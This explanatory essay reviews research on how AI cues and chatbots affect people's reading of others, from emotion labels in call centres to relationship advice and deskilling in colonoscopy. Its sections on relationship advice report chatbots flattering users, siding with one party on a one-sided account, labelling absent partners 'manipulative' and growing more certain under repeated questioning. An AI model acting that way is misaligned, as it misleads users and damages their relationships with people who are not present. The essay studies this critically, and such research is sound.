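The formula also shows why Beck and colleagues' finding about sceptics may not hold for a more accurate AI. The AI in their scored tables was wrong more often than right. For example, a sceptic who accepts 70% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones would score 70% however accurate the AI is. An enthusiast who accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 45% of wrong ones would score 64% with an AI that is right on three tables out of seven, but about 86% with one that is right 90% of the time. The best attitude therefore depends on how accurate the AI is.

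In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed differences in performance in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A little of that loss may come from picking the better of the two after each experiment, which favours whichever got lucky.

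The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks:

| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
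| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |

The AI misidentified 27 of every 100 bird photographs, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors to reach 90% accuracy. On reviews, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The lie-detection results fit this explanation, since judges who could barely tell lies from truths made a better classifier's verdicts less accurate.

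Newer evidence gives little sign that the losses were limited to older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But a loss appears in their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. The ranges of uncertainty around the old and new losses overlap, so the figures don't show that pairs are getting worse.

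The AI agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. The update also excluded simple classifiers and simulated AI, which leaves out most of the experiments on emotion labels and lie flags. It is most useful here as evidence that the general pattern holds with newer systems. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this could reflect other differences between the studies.

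A person can also improve a machine's answer without making the final decision. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone. The doctors and models made different mistakes, which cancelled out when the researchers combined their answers, as with the photographs of eyes. An agent working alone with a screen can't take a vote, and if the label has already influenced their opinion, their mistakes will resemble the machine's.

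### What is different about judging people

A radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy whether the AI was right about a scan, but a customer service agent almost never learns whether a customer was angry, and a recruiter doesn't find out how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study failed to correct meaningless labels even though they got an immediate, accurate result for every patient, which is far more feedback than people who judge feelings or honesty usually get.

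The errors agents notice are probably the obvious ones. An agent would reject the label "happy" for a customer who is shouting, much as Beck and colleagues' participants rejected misspelled numbers, but would be less likely to notice that a polite customer labelled "calm" was furious. If agents judge the software by the errors they catch, they may think it is more accurate than it is. If they are overconfident in their own reading of people, they may instead count every disagreement as the software's mistake. The company can count how often agents overrule the software, but without knowing what customers felt, neither the company nor the agents can tell how often overruling it was right, or work out r and s.

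Diagnosing autism is one of the medical tasks closest to reading people, because clinicians base it largely on how a child behaves. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI aid were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was right and 40% when it was wrong. They also seemed somewhat more confident with the aid, but their confidence didn't track whether it was correct. Clinicians can at least compare their diagnosis with a specialist's assessment, while an agent may have no check except their own feeling of confidence.

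Judging people has social consequences that reading a scan doesn't, which may be one reason people hesitate to act on a "lie" flag. Where lies are rare and most flags are wrong, this reluctance can make their judgments more accurate. It would do harm in a fraud unit that sees only suspicious claims, where most flags might be correct.

Letting the agent overrule the machine may work better for emotion labels than for lie detection. The agent hears what the customer says and can see what has gone wrong with their account, while software that analyses only the voice has neither kind of information. If this makes the agent better than the software, the two together could do well, as people and machines did with the birds. Spotting lies is more like spotting fake hotel reviews, because people do it so poorly that they have little basis for choosing which of the machine's verdicts to reject.

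## What happens when a chatbot interprets someone from one side's account?

The call-centre agent can check a label against the customer's voice, which the software has also analysed. People who ask a chatbot about someone in their private life can't check its answer this way. Suppose the agent's sister cancels dinner with the message "can't make it, sorry", and the agent asks a chatbot what she meant. The chatbot has only her four words and whatever else the agent tells it, which may not include the fact that the agent cancelled the last two dinners.

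A chatbot can reason well about the agent's story and still be wrong about the sister, because the story is incomplete. It answers in prose, without an error rate, and developers have no verified explanation of why the sister cancelled dinner to check the answer against. The agent may also prefer some answers to others, and can keep asking until they get one they like.

### What people ask and what chatbots answer

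Many people ask AI for help with their relationships. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Of the 20 people who tried *ASIDE* (2026), a tool that helps couples revisit an argument, 13 had used AI after a conflict, though volunteers for such a study may be unusually keen on AI. Neither figure separates asking what someone meant from asking what to do, so it's unclear how often people ask AI to interpret someone else.

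Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and that 12% of those conversations concerned relationships. An automated grader, itself a Claude model, found sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong based only on the user's account. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Anthropic then trained newer models on similar situations and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Studies of older models may therefore overstate the problem in current ones.

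Chatbots can also be overconfident without flattering anyone. Yuan, Han and colleagues (*What Did They Mean?*, 2026) gave three models from early 2025 24 ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had turned cold. The researchers judged that only nine of the 72 replies preserved the uncertainty. Their standard was strict, because a reply failed if it recommended an action that assumed one reading of the situation. One failed reply suggested a direct but gentle conversation with a friend about an unpaid debt, which is arguably the best way to find out what the friend was thinking. Only 29 replies settled on a single account of what had happened. In nine of those, the model replaced the user's interpretation with an equally confident alternative, for example by telling a student they were probably reading too much into a teacher's behaviour.

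Repeated questions can make a chatbot's interpretation more certain and more favourable to the storyteller. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 604 ambiguous stories, each followed by three further requests that added no new facts. They scored each interpretation of the storyteller as −1 (unfavourable), 0 or 1 (favourable), then multiplied the score by one third if the model called the interpretation possible, two thirds if likely and one if certain. On this scale, 100% would mean that every interpretation was favourable and certain. The average rose from 3.8% to 17.7% over the conversation. The last request asked for a clearer answer, which could explain some of the rise. But models given that request without the earlier conversation were less certain and less favourable, so the repeated questions seem to have contributed too.

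In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. Among the moderate and severe cases, the most common subject was what other people think and feel. Claude sometimes called users' partners "narcissistic" or "manipulative", and some users appeared to end relationships on that basis. The researchers had only the chats, so they couldn't tell whether any of the partners deserved these labels.

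### How affirmation affects the person who asks

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. They calculated the share of replies that endorsed the user's action, including only replies that clearly took a position.

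The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This gap appears to be in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. On the requests for advice, people affirmed 39% of the time and the gap averaged 48 points, which would put the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead reports that a model is 49% more likely to affirm someone.

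The models also affirmed 51% of the Reddit posters and 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions. The human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% by design, because the researchers had chosen posts where voters found the poster to be in the wrong. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives a subtle example of affirmation, in which a user had pretended to their girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. The model replied that the user's actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

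The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Some participants got a sycophantic reply or chatbot, which affirmed what they had done, and the rest got one that disapproved. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

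| | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Increase in feeling "in the right" | 2.07 points (62%) | 1.55 points (43%) | 1.03 points (25%) |
| Decrease in willingness to repair | 1.34 points (28%) | 1.04 points (21%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

These differences are between people the AI affirmed and people it criticised, so they don't show the effect of affirmation alone. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The percentages imply that the affirmed groups rated themselves between about 5.1 and 5.3 in all three experiments, while the criticised groups averaged roughly 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2. The effect was therefore smaller in the live chats mainly because the criticised people were surer of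 themselves there. They may have been harder to persuade about their own lives, or more of them may really have been in the right.

That second possibility matters for the claim that sycophancy distorts judgment. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit vote provides a rough standard, and affirmation moved people away from it. The live chats had no such standard because nobody heard from the other party. The disapproving chatbot also had only one side of the story, and it must have misled any participants who had behaved well. The live experiment does show that people's opinions of their own conduct moved towards a position the researchers had assigned to the chatbot in advance.

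The AI's response also affected what participants wrote to the other person. In their letters, 75% of those the AI had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had affirmed. The researchers didn't follow up to see whether anyone reconciled.

Neither a friendlier tone nor a label saying a person wrote the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, although participants trusted replies more when they thought a human had written them. In the earlier experiment with sad and happy faces, by contrast, people changed their answers more often when they believed the advice came from an AI. Perhaps people expect an AI to be better than a person at averaging faces, but not at judging a dispute with a friend.

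People rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. According to Stanford, they rated the affirming and disapproving AIs as equally objective, so they may not have noticed that the affirming one was taking their side.

Warning people may help only a little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with an affirming chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. Two versions of this warning lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, which could not be distinguished from no effect. But the title overstates the contrast, because the data are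 compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20 in that belief, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 would be large enough to matter.

### What critics dispute

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about Cheng and colleagues' study. Meng's main objection, quoted in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, is that online commenters may be a poor stand-in for the people we normally ask, who are likely to be sycophantic too. Without a chatbot, we would probably ask a friend, and friends often take our side.

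In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that they wanted to compare AI with people who had no stake in the conflict, because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. They add that paid online raters gave similar results, but acknowledge that nobody knows how close friends would compare. Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots are unusually sycophantic, but it doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two AI responses with each other.

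Comparing a model's answers to both sides of a conflict can reveal sycophancy without needing to know how people would have answered. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models given opposing versions of Reddit conflicts affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases. It seems unlikely that nobody was at fault in so many of them. If the sister asked the same chatbot about the dinner, it might well take her side too.

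Meng agrees with Cheng and colleagues that training models on users' preferences encourages sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) complicates this by measuring sycophancy at successive stages of training. In SmolLM3, a small open model, training on example answers raised the share of replies that validated Reddit posters who were in the wrong from 5% to 62%. Later training on preferences lowered it to 52%. This is only one model, and the example answers may have reflected what users like, but the result suggests that developers should check those examples as well as users' ratings.

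### Whether people think differently about the other person

The user can decide they were right about the dinner without thinking any worse of their sister. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their own conduct and their willingness to repair the conflict, so the answers don't show what participants thought of the other person's motives. The closest evidence in the paper is an exploratory finding that affirming replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. This finding describes what participants read, which may differ from what they came to believe.

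*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, a preregistered study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to an affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to a neutral one.

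The two studies don't establish that affirmation changes only how people see themselves. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, while the study of blame compared it with neutrality, which would probably produce a smaller difference on any question. To settle this, an experiment would need to include affirming, neutral and disapproving chatbots and ask participants how they see both themselves and the other person. It should also ask about motives separately from blame, because the agent might come to believe that their sister is avoiding them without blaming her for it.

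Ibrahim and colleagues did find a small change in what people expected of someone else. They had 592 people discuss a personal situation with an affirming or neutral chatbot, then imagine discussing it with a friend, partner or relative they would normally confide in. Those who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make this person understand them, by 0.18 standard deviations, even though the person had done nothing in the meantime to cause the change.

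### Putting the absent person's side

A chatbot could respond to the agent by suggesting how the dinner looked to the sister. The warning-label paper proposes replies that include several perspectives, but its experiment didn't test them. The study of blame partly tested the idea with a neutral chatbot, which the researchers intended to present multiple perspectives. People who used it didn't consider the other person's view any more than people who used the affirming one. However, the researchers made the neutral chatbot by removing validating language from ordinary replies. They didn't tell it to make the best case for the absent person, which might have had more effect.

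*GroupEnvoy* (2026) tested a chatbot that spoke for an absent group during another group's discussion. The comparison group read the same information as text. The chatbot's advantage wasn't statistically significant, but the estimated effects on anxiety about the other group and on perspective-taking were medium to large, which suggests the study was too small to settle the question. Some participants left the perspective-taking to the chatbot. The agent could do the same by reading a paragraph about the sister's feelings and deciding that they had considered her side.

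GroupEnvoy drew on what members of the absent group had said in their own discussions, but a chatbot speaking for the sister would have to invent her view from the agent's story. It could usefully remind the agent that the sister might be ill, busy or hurt, but it would have no evidence about which of these was true.

Other remedies aim to make the chatbot less partial. Stanford reports that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, but being harder on the agent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate about the sister. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests hiding which side the user is on. The study presented 60 disputes from both parties' points of view, swapped which party was the user, and let a model consult a copy of itself that didn't know which party that was.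 The two models tested mostly deferred to the copy's decision. This could remove favouritism when the chatbot has both accounts, but the agent has supplied only one, and hiding the agent's name wouldn't restore what they left out.

The missing information has to come from the person being interpreted. Couples who used a chatbot together in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) often described it as a neutral facilitator. This is weak evidence that it was neutral, since Cheng and colleagues' participants called sycophantic models "objective" and "fair". But each partner was at least there to object. In *ASIDE*, ten couples revisited an old text-message argument. Each partner separately edited an AI's guesses about the thoughts and feelings behind the messages, and then both saw the two versions together. The study was exploratory, and it required both partners' consent and an argument more than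 a week old. For a cancelled dinner, the agent could learn much the same by phoning their sister.

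## Does the effect last once the AI is gone?

When the agent phones their sister, no screen labels her tone. After months of emotion labels at work and chatbot interpretations at home, the agent might read her better than before, worse, or just as well but with more confidence.

To tell these effects apart, researchers have to test people without the AI, both before they start using it and after they stop. They also need a comparison group that does the same work over the same period without AI. Suppose agents recognise 60 of 100 annoyed callers before their company installs emotion software, and 52 after the company removes it. That looks like a loss of skill. But if agents at a branch that never had the software went from 60 to 54, perhaps because callers had become harder to read, the software explains only two of the eight lost callers:

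Effect of the AI = (52 − 60) − (54 − 60) = −2

Researchers need to measure confidence separately, because an agent who still recognises 60 callers may now believe they recognise 80. The timing of the final test also matters, because a test five minutes after the AI is removed can't show what people will be able to do a month later.

### Glasses that read faces for children

A trial of smart glasses for autistic children comes close to testing whether emotion cues can teach people to read others. The system, Superpower Glass, runs on Google Glass, which has a camera and a small display. It detects the expression on the face in front of the child and gives a cue about it. HealthExec's *AI-driven wearable acts as social guide for children with autism* describes the 2019 trial, in which Voss and colleagues studied 71 children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving a standard behavioural therapy.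 The researchers randomly assigned 40 to use the glasses as well and 31 to continue with therapy alone. According to The Transmitter's *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say*, the children with glasses were supposed to use them in four 20-minute sessions a week for six weeks, three with a parent and one with their therapist.

Children with the glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others on the socialisation part of the Vineland scales, which measure everyday behaviour. This difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 8 points. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Superpower Glass improves socialization in children with autism* compares the difference with the gains from standard therapy.

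It is much less clear that the children had become better at reading faces. The Vineland scales rely on what parents report, and the parents knew whether their child had the glasses. Children with the glasses also did better on the trial's three other main measures, including a direct test of recognising emotions, but not by enough to pass the strict threshold that the researchers had set because they were testing four outcomes. The researchers also asked parents in the glasses group, but not the others, to play with their child for about an hour a week, so the play may have helped more than the cues did. The Transmitter calls the gains "fleeting". PsychiatryOnline notes that Dennis Wall, who led the team, founded Cognoa, a company that was working to sell the therapy.

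An earlier pilot with 14 families, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, did find better emotion recognition, but it had no comparison group. Children kept the glasses for 4 to 19 weeks, and those who used them on more days didn't reliably improve more, though 14 children are too few to settle that. A follow-up study of 20 participants, listed by Veeva as *Investigation of mechanisms of action in Superpower Glass*, compares a version of the glasses aimed at looking at faces with one aimed at recognising emotions. This could help show which part of the system matters, but because both groups use the glasses, it can't show how either version compares with having none.

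*Efficacy of a digital intervention on visual scan pattern for faces* used a fairer comparison. For two months, 25 autistic children practised recognising emotions on an app while 25 others trained their memory. The emotion group improved more, in symptoms and in how they looked at faces. Both groups had a training programme, so extra attention from adults can't easily explain the difference. But the app gave lessons rather than live cues about the person the child was talking to.

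### Coaching people to show empathy

Coaching people on what to say has produced clearer gains. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort an AI that played someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a parent's cancer. Each participant had three text conversations of about four minutes each. Between conversations, some got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched short videos by a human expert, some got both, and a control group got neither. The coach didn't help during the conversations, so the second and third measured what participants could do by themselves after its advice.

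An AI model scored each conversation. It added points for encouraging the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing understanding. It subtracted points for unrequested advice, talking about oneself and dismissing feelings. Compared with the control group, scores rose by 0.55 standard deviations with the videos, 0.98 with the coach and 1.26 with both. About 22% of the coached participants improved by more than measurement error could explain, against 3% of the control group. The control group had the same conversations without feedback, so people learned very little from practice alone. The videos, which last 92 seconds in total, reduced unrequested advice about as much as the coach did.

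The coach and the scorer were both GPT-4o, and the coach taught the same six habits that the scorer looked for, so higher scores partly show that people had followed instructions. As a check, 150 human raters compared pairs of conversations, and they usually preferred the higher-scoring one when the gap was large. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer a coached participant's later conversation about two-thirds of the time, but their own statistical model implies about 58% for the coach's average gain of 2.9 points. In that model, raters would choose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the gap is one point and 65% when it is five.

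Participants had learned to express empathy, which is different from recognising what someone feels. The AI partner described its troubles outright, whereas the agent's sister wrote four words. The session took about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether participants were any better at comforting a real friend a week later.

It does show that people are poor judges of their own skill. After their conversations, 87% of participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the scorer rated only 9% as doing so effectively. The scorer may have been too strict, but that wouldn't explain why participants' ratings of themselves were almost unrelated to their scores. People who are sure that relying on an AI hasn't weakened their skill may therefore be wrong.

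### Doctors who found less without the AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

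The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined on days when it was off in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

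No group of doctors went without the software throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The workload also grew. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

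The results give other reasons for doubt. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become worse and the software made up only part of the loss. The gap could also be chance. Much of the overall drop came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A group with an unusually high rate in one period will often have a lower rate in the next, even if its skill hasn't changed.

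In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. A doctor might spend less effort on scanning for growths and more on inspecting the whole bowel or deciding what to remove. That could be sensible until the tool fails. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

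A later Norwegian study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors |
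|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What they had to find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Found without AI, before | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Found with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Found without AI, later | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When the later test took place | On days off from the AI | After the AI had gone | After the AI had gone |

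The last row may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days and may have relaxed when they knew it was off. The Norwegian doctors had to work without it from then on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once the software is gone. If so, it resembles a lapse of attention more than a lost ability. But their results for experienced doctors are compatible with a drop of around five points, and the study had no comparison group either. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout the study's more than three years, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

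The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another long study reassuring. In that study, unaided detection held steady for three years after the software arrived, though Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can also improve for other reasons over that time. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. That seems right, and the Norwegian results make a large permanent loss less likely.

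### From polyps to people

These results may not carry over to the call centre, where the effect could be larger or smaller. Doctors practise colonoscopy only at work, so software that does the searching can take away most of their practice, but the agent also reads friends and strangers outside work without AI labels. People are also poor at spotting lies to begin with, so they have little of that skill to lose.

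Budzyń and colleagues could detect a drop in doctors' performance only because a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma. A call centre has no such test for anger, so its agents could get worse for years without anyone noticing. The skill they are most likely to lose is probably attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI help. An agent who expects the software to label a caller's mood might likewise listen less closely, and miss the annoyance in a polite sentence when the software misses it too.

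The experiments on emotion labels and lie flags didn't test whether the effect lasts. Von Schenk, Kleinberg, Loconte and their colleagues never took the detector away and retested the same judges. The people who picked up a network's bias about sad faces were still using the network when the researchers measured that bias. These experiments therefore provide no direct evidence on whether AI leaves people worse at reading emotions or spotting lies once it is gone.

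The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomised trial, scheduled to run through 2026, that follows people over several months of chatbot use. The trial tests whether they come to see and value other people differently, for instance because they get used to an agreeable chatbot. Such a change would be a lasting effect on what people expect of others, but it wouldn't show whether they read others less accurately.

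### Borrowed confidence

People can also keep some of an AI's confidence without any of its accuracy. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people short profiles of strangers, with details such as age, education and occupation, and asked whether each stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants also said how sure they were, from 51% to 100%. They judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. In the middle stage, they answered before seeing the AI's answer and its confidence. The AI was right 80% of the time and was about 80% confident on average. Participants working alone were right 64% of the time.

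The gap between participants' average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI appeared. After it had gone, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start, so about 70% of the change remained. Participants' accuracy hadn't changed. Most of them were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made them more overconfident. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time might go from 72% sure to 76% sure. Participants' confidence was weakly linked to their accuracy in the first stage, but that link had disappeared by the last.

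Li and colleagues had no group that judged all 120 profiles without AI, so practice alone may have made participants more confident. The researchers reply that the AI didn't simply raise everyone's confidence, because some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less so. But people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, and this tendency combined with a general rise in confidence could produce a similar pattern. The last stage also came straight after the second, in a session of about half an hour.

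The lasting change was smaller with feedback, which practice alone can't easily explain. Among the half of participants who learned after each answer whether they had been right, the change that remained at the end was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Among those without feedback, it was 0.41. People who can see how often they are right have less reason to match their confidence to the AI's. The call-centre agent has no such record, and if the screen shows "angry, 90%" all day, they may start to feel 90% sure of their own readings too. The participants were predicting incomes from profiles, though, and the size of the effect could be quite different for people hearing anger in a voice.

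### Practice or replacement

The same label could train the agent or replace their judgment, depending on when they see it. To practice, the agent decides what a caller feels before seeing the label, finds out whether they were right, works out what they missed and tries again with another caller. If the label appears first, the agent can handle the call without listening for how the caller feels. They also never find out which callers they would have misread, so they have no mistakes to learn from.

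Colonoscopy software falls between the two. It can mark a growth before the doctor notices it, so the doctor can't know whether they would have found it alone. This may be why the less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with the software but, after adjustment for differences between patients, did no better without it afterwards than they had before. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that beginners who trained with AI later performed higher-quality colonoscopies than those who trained without it. This retrospective study covered only six doctors, so differences between them could explain the result. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that live help always prevents learning.

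Answering before seeing the AI's label is good practice only if the label is right. Participants in the face experiment answered first and still picked up the network's bias, whereas the accurate algorithm improved people's judgments of the moving dots. An agent who practised with emotion software would learn its mistakes too.

An experiment could separate the two uses by showing some agents the label before they judge a caller, some after, and some not at all, then testing everyone without labels a month later. The callers would have to report their own feelings, or the test would only measure agreement with the software. A company could also use such reports for training, by asking some callers how they felt during the call and showing the agent their answers next to the agent's own guess.

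## What happens in workplaces and at borders that use these systems?

In some call centres, the software also reads the agents. The supervisor judging an agent may see only a summary and never hear the call. Most field evidence about these systems comes from the people being read. Much less is known about how the readings affect the supervisors, recruiters or border guards who use them.

### Who sees the reading

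The insurer MetLife uses software that analyzes agents' voices for energy, pace and tone. Tech Brew reports that a coffee cup appears on the screen when an agent sounds tired. About 1,500 agents were using the system, made by Cogito, when Kevin Roose described it in a 2019 New York Times article, *A Machine May Not Take Your Job, but One Could Become Your Boss*. The software showed agents prompts during calls and totaled them on a dashboard for the supervisor.

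Agents and supervisors therefore use the same cue for different decisions. An agent deciding how to speak next can ignore the coffee cup because they know whether they are tired. But a supervisor deciding who needs coaching sees a count of coffee cups without knowing how many were mistakes. *AB 1883* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the California Federation of Labor Unions as saying that supervisors at MetLife and another insurer, Humana, received reports showing which agents had triggered the most suggestions. The federation was campaigning to ban such tools, but its account fits what Roose saw at MetLife.

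MetLife told Roose that customer satisfaction had risen by 13% with the software. Roose mentions no comparison group, so other changes could explain the rise. Even if the software caused it, it may have done so by making agents sound livelier, without making anyone better at reading other people.

Burger King's system is simpler. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports a trial in 500 US restaurants. The headset assistant, called Patty, can track how often employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. An employee who says "thank you" resentfully would count as friendly. According to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners with its new AI chatbot*, managers can ask how friendly their restaurant is, and the company is working on adding tone of voice.

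Burger King told Durbin that it wants to coach teams and isn't scoring individuals. But when one employee handles the drive-through all morning, the restaurant's score for that morning is also that employee's score.

Driver monitoring usually looks for tiredness or distraction, which are easier to check than feelings. For example, a reaction-time test can show whether a driver is too tired. EU rules require new cars to warn drowsy drivers, while employers' systems often inform managers as well. The mining-equipment company Wenco sells SmartCap, a headband that estimates fatigue from brain waves and warns the wearer. It also sells software that lets the employer monitor the data. These systems can also affect pay. In *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021), Lauren Kaori Gurley of Vice reported that delivery drivers had lost bonuses after cameras wrongly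 flagged them for actions such as looking at a side mirror.

### Products, patents and confirmed use

Evidence for other uses is thinner. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* summarises a feature by the journalist Ellen Cushing, who ran the program MorphCast on her own face during a meeting with her boss. The program labelled her mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". Her experiment shows that anyone can buy such a reading, but it doesn't show how many managers do. The feature also mentions software that analyses the mood of workplace messages, and reports that the furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate and breathing.

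In hiring, the reading would normally go to a recruiter deciding whom to interview or promote. The company Imentiv markets emotion analysis for this use, but that doesn't show that recruiters act on it. In a better-known case, the American Civil Liberties Union alleges that HireVue, which sells automated video interviews, and the software company Intuit denied a promotion to a deaf employee, whose rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims. HireVue had announced in 2021 that it no longer analysed applicants' faces, so the case is weak evidence about facial emotion recognition, though it shows how feedback on someone's manner can penalise a disability.

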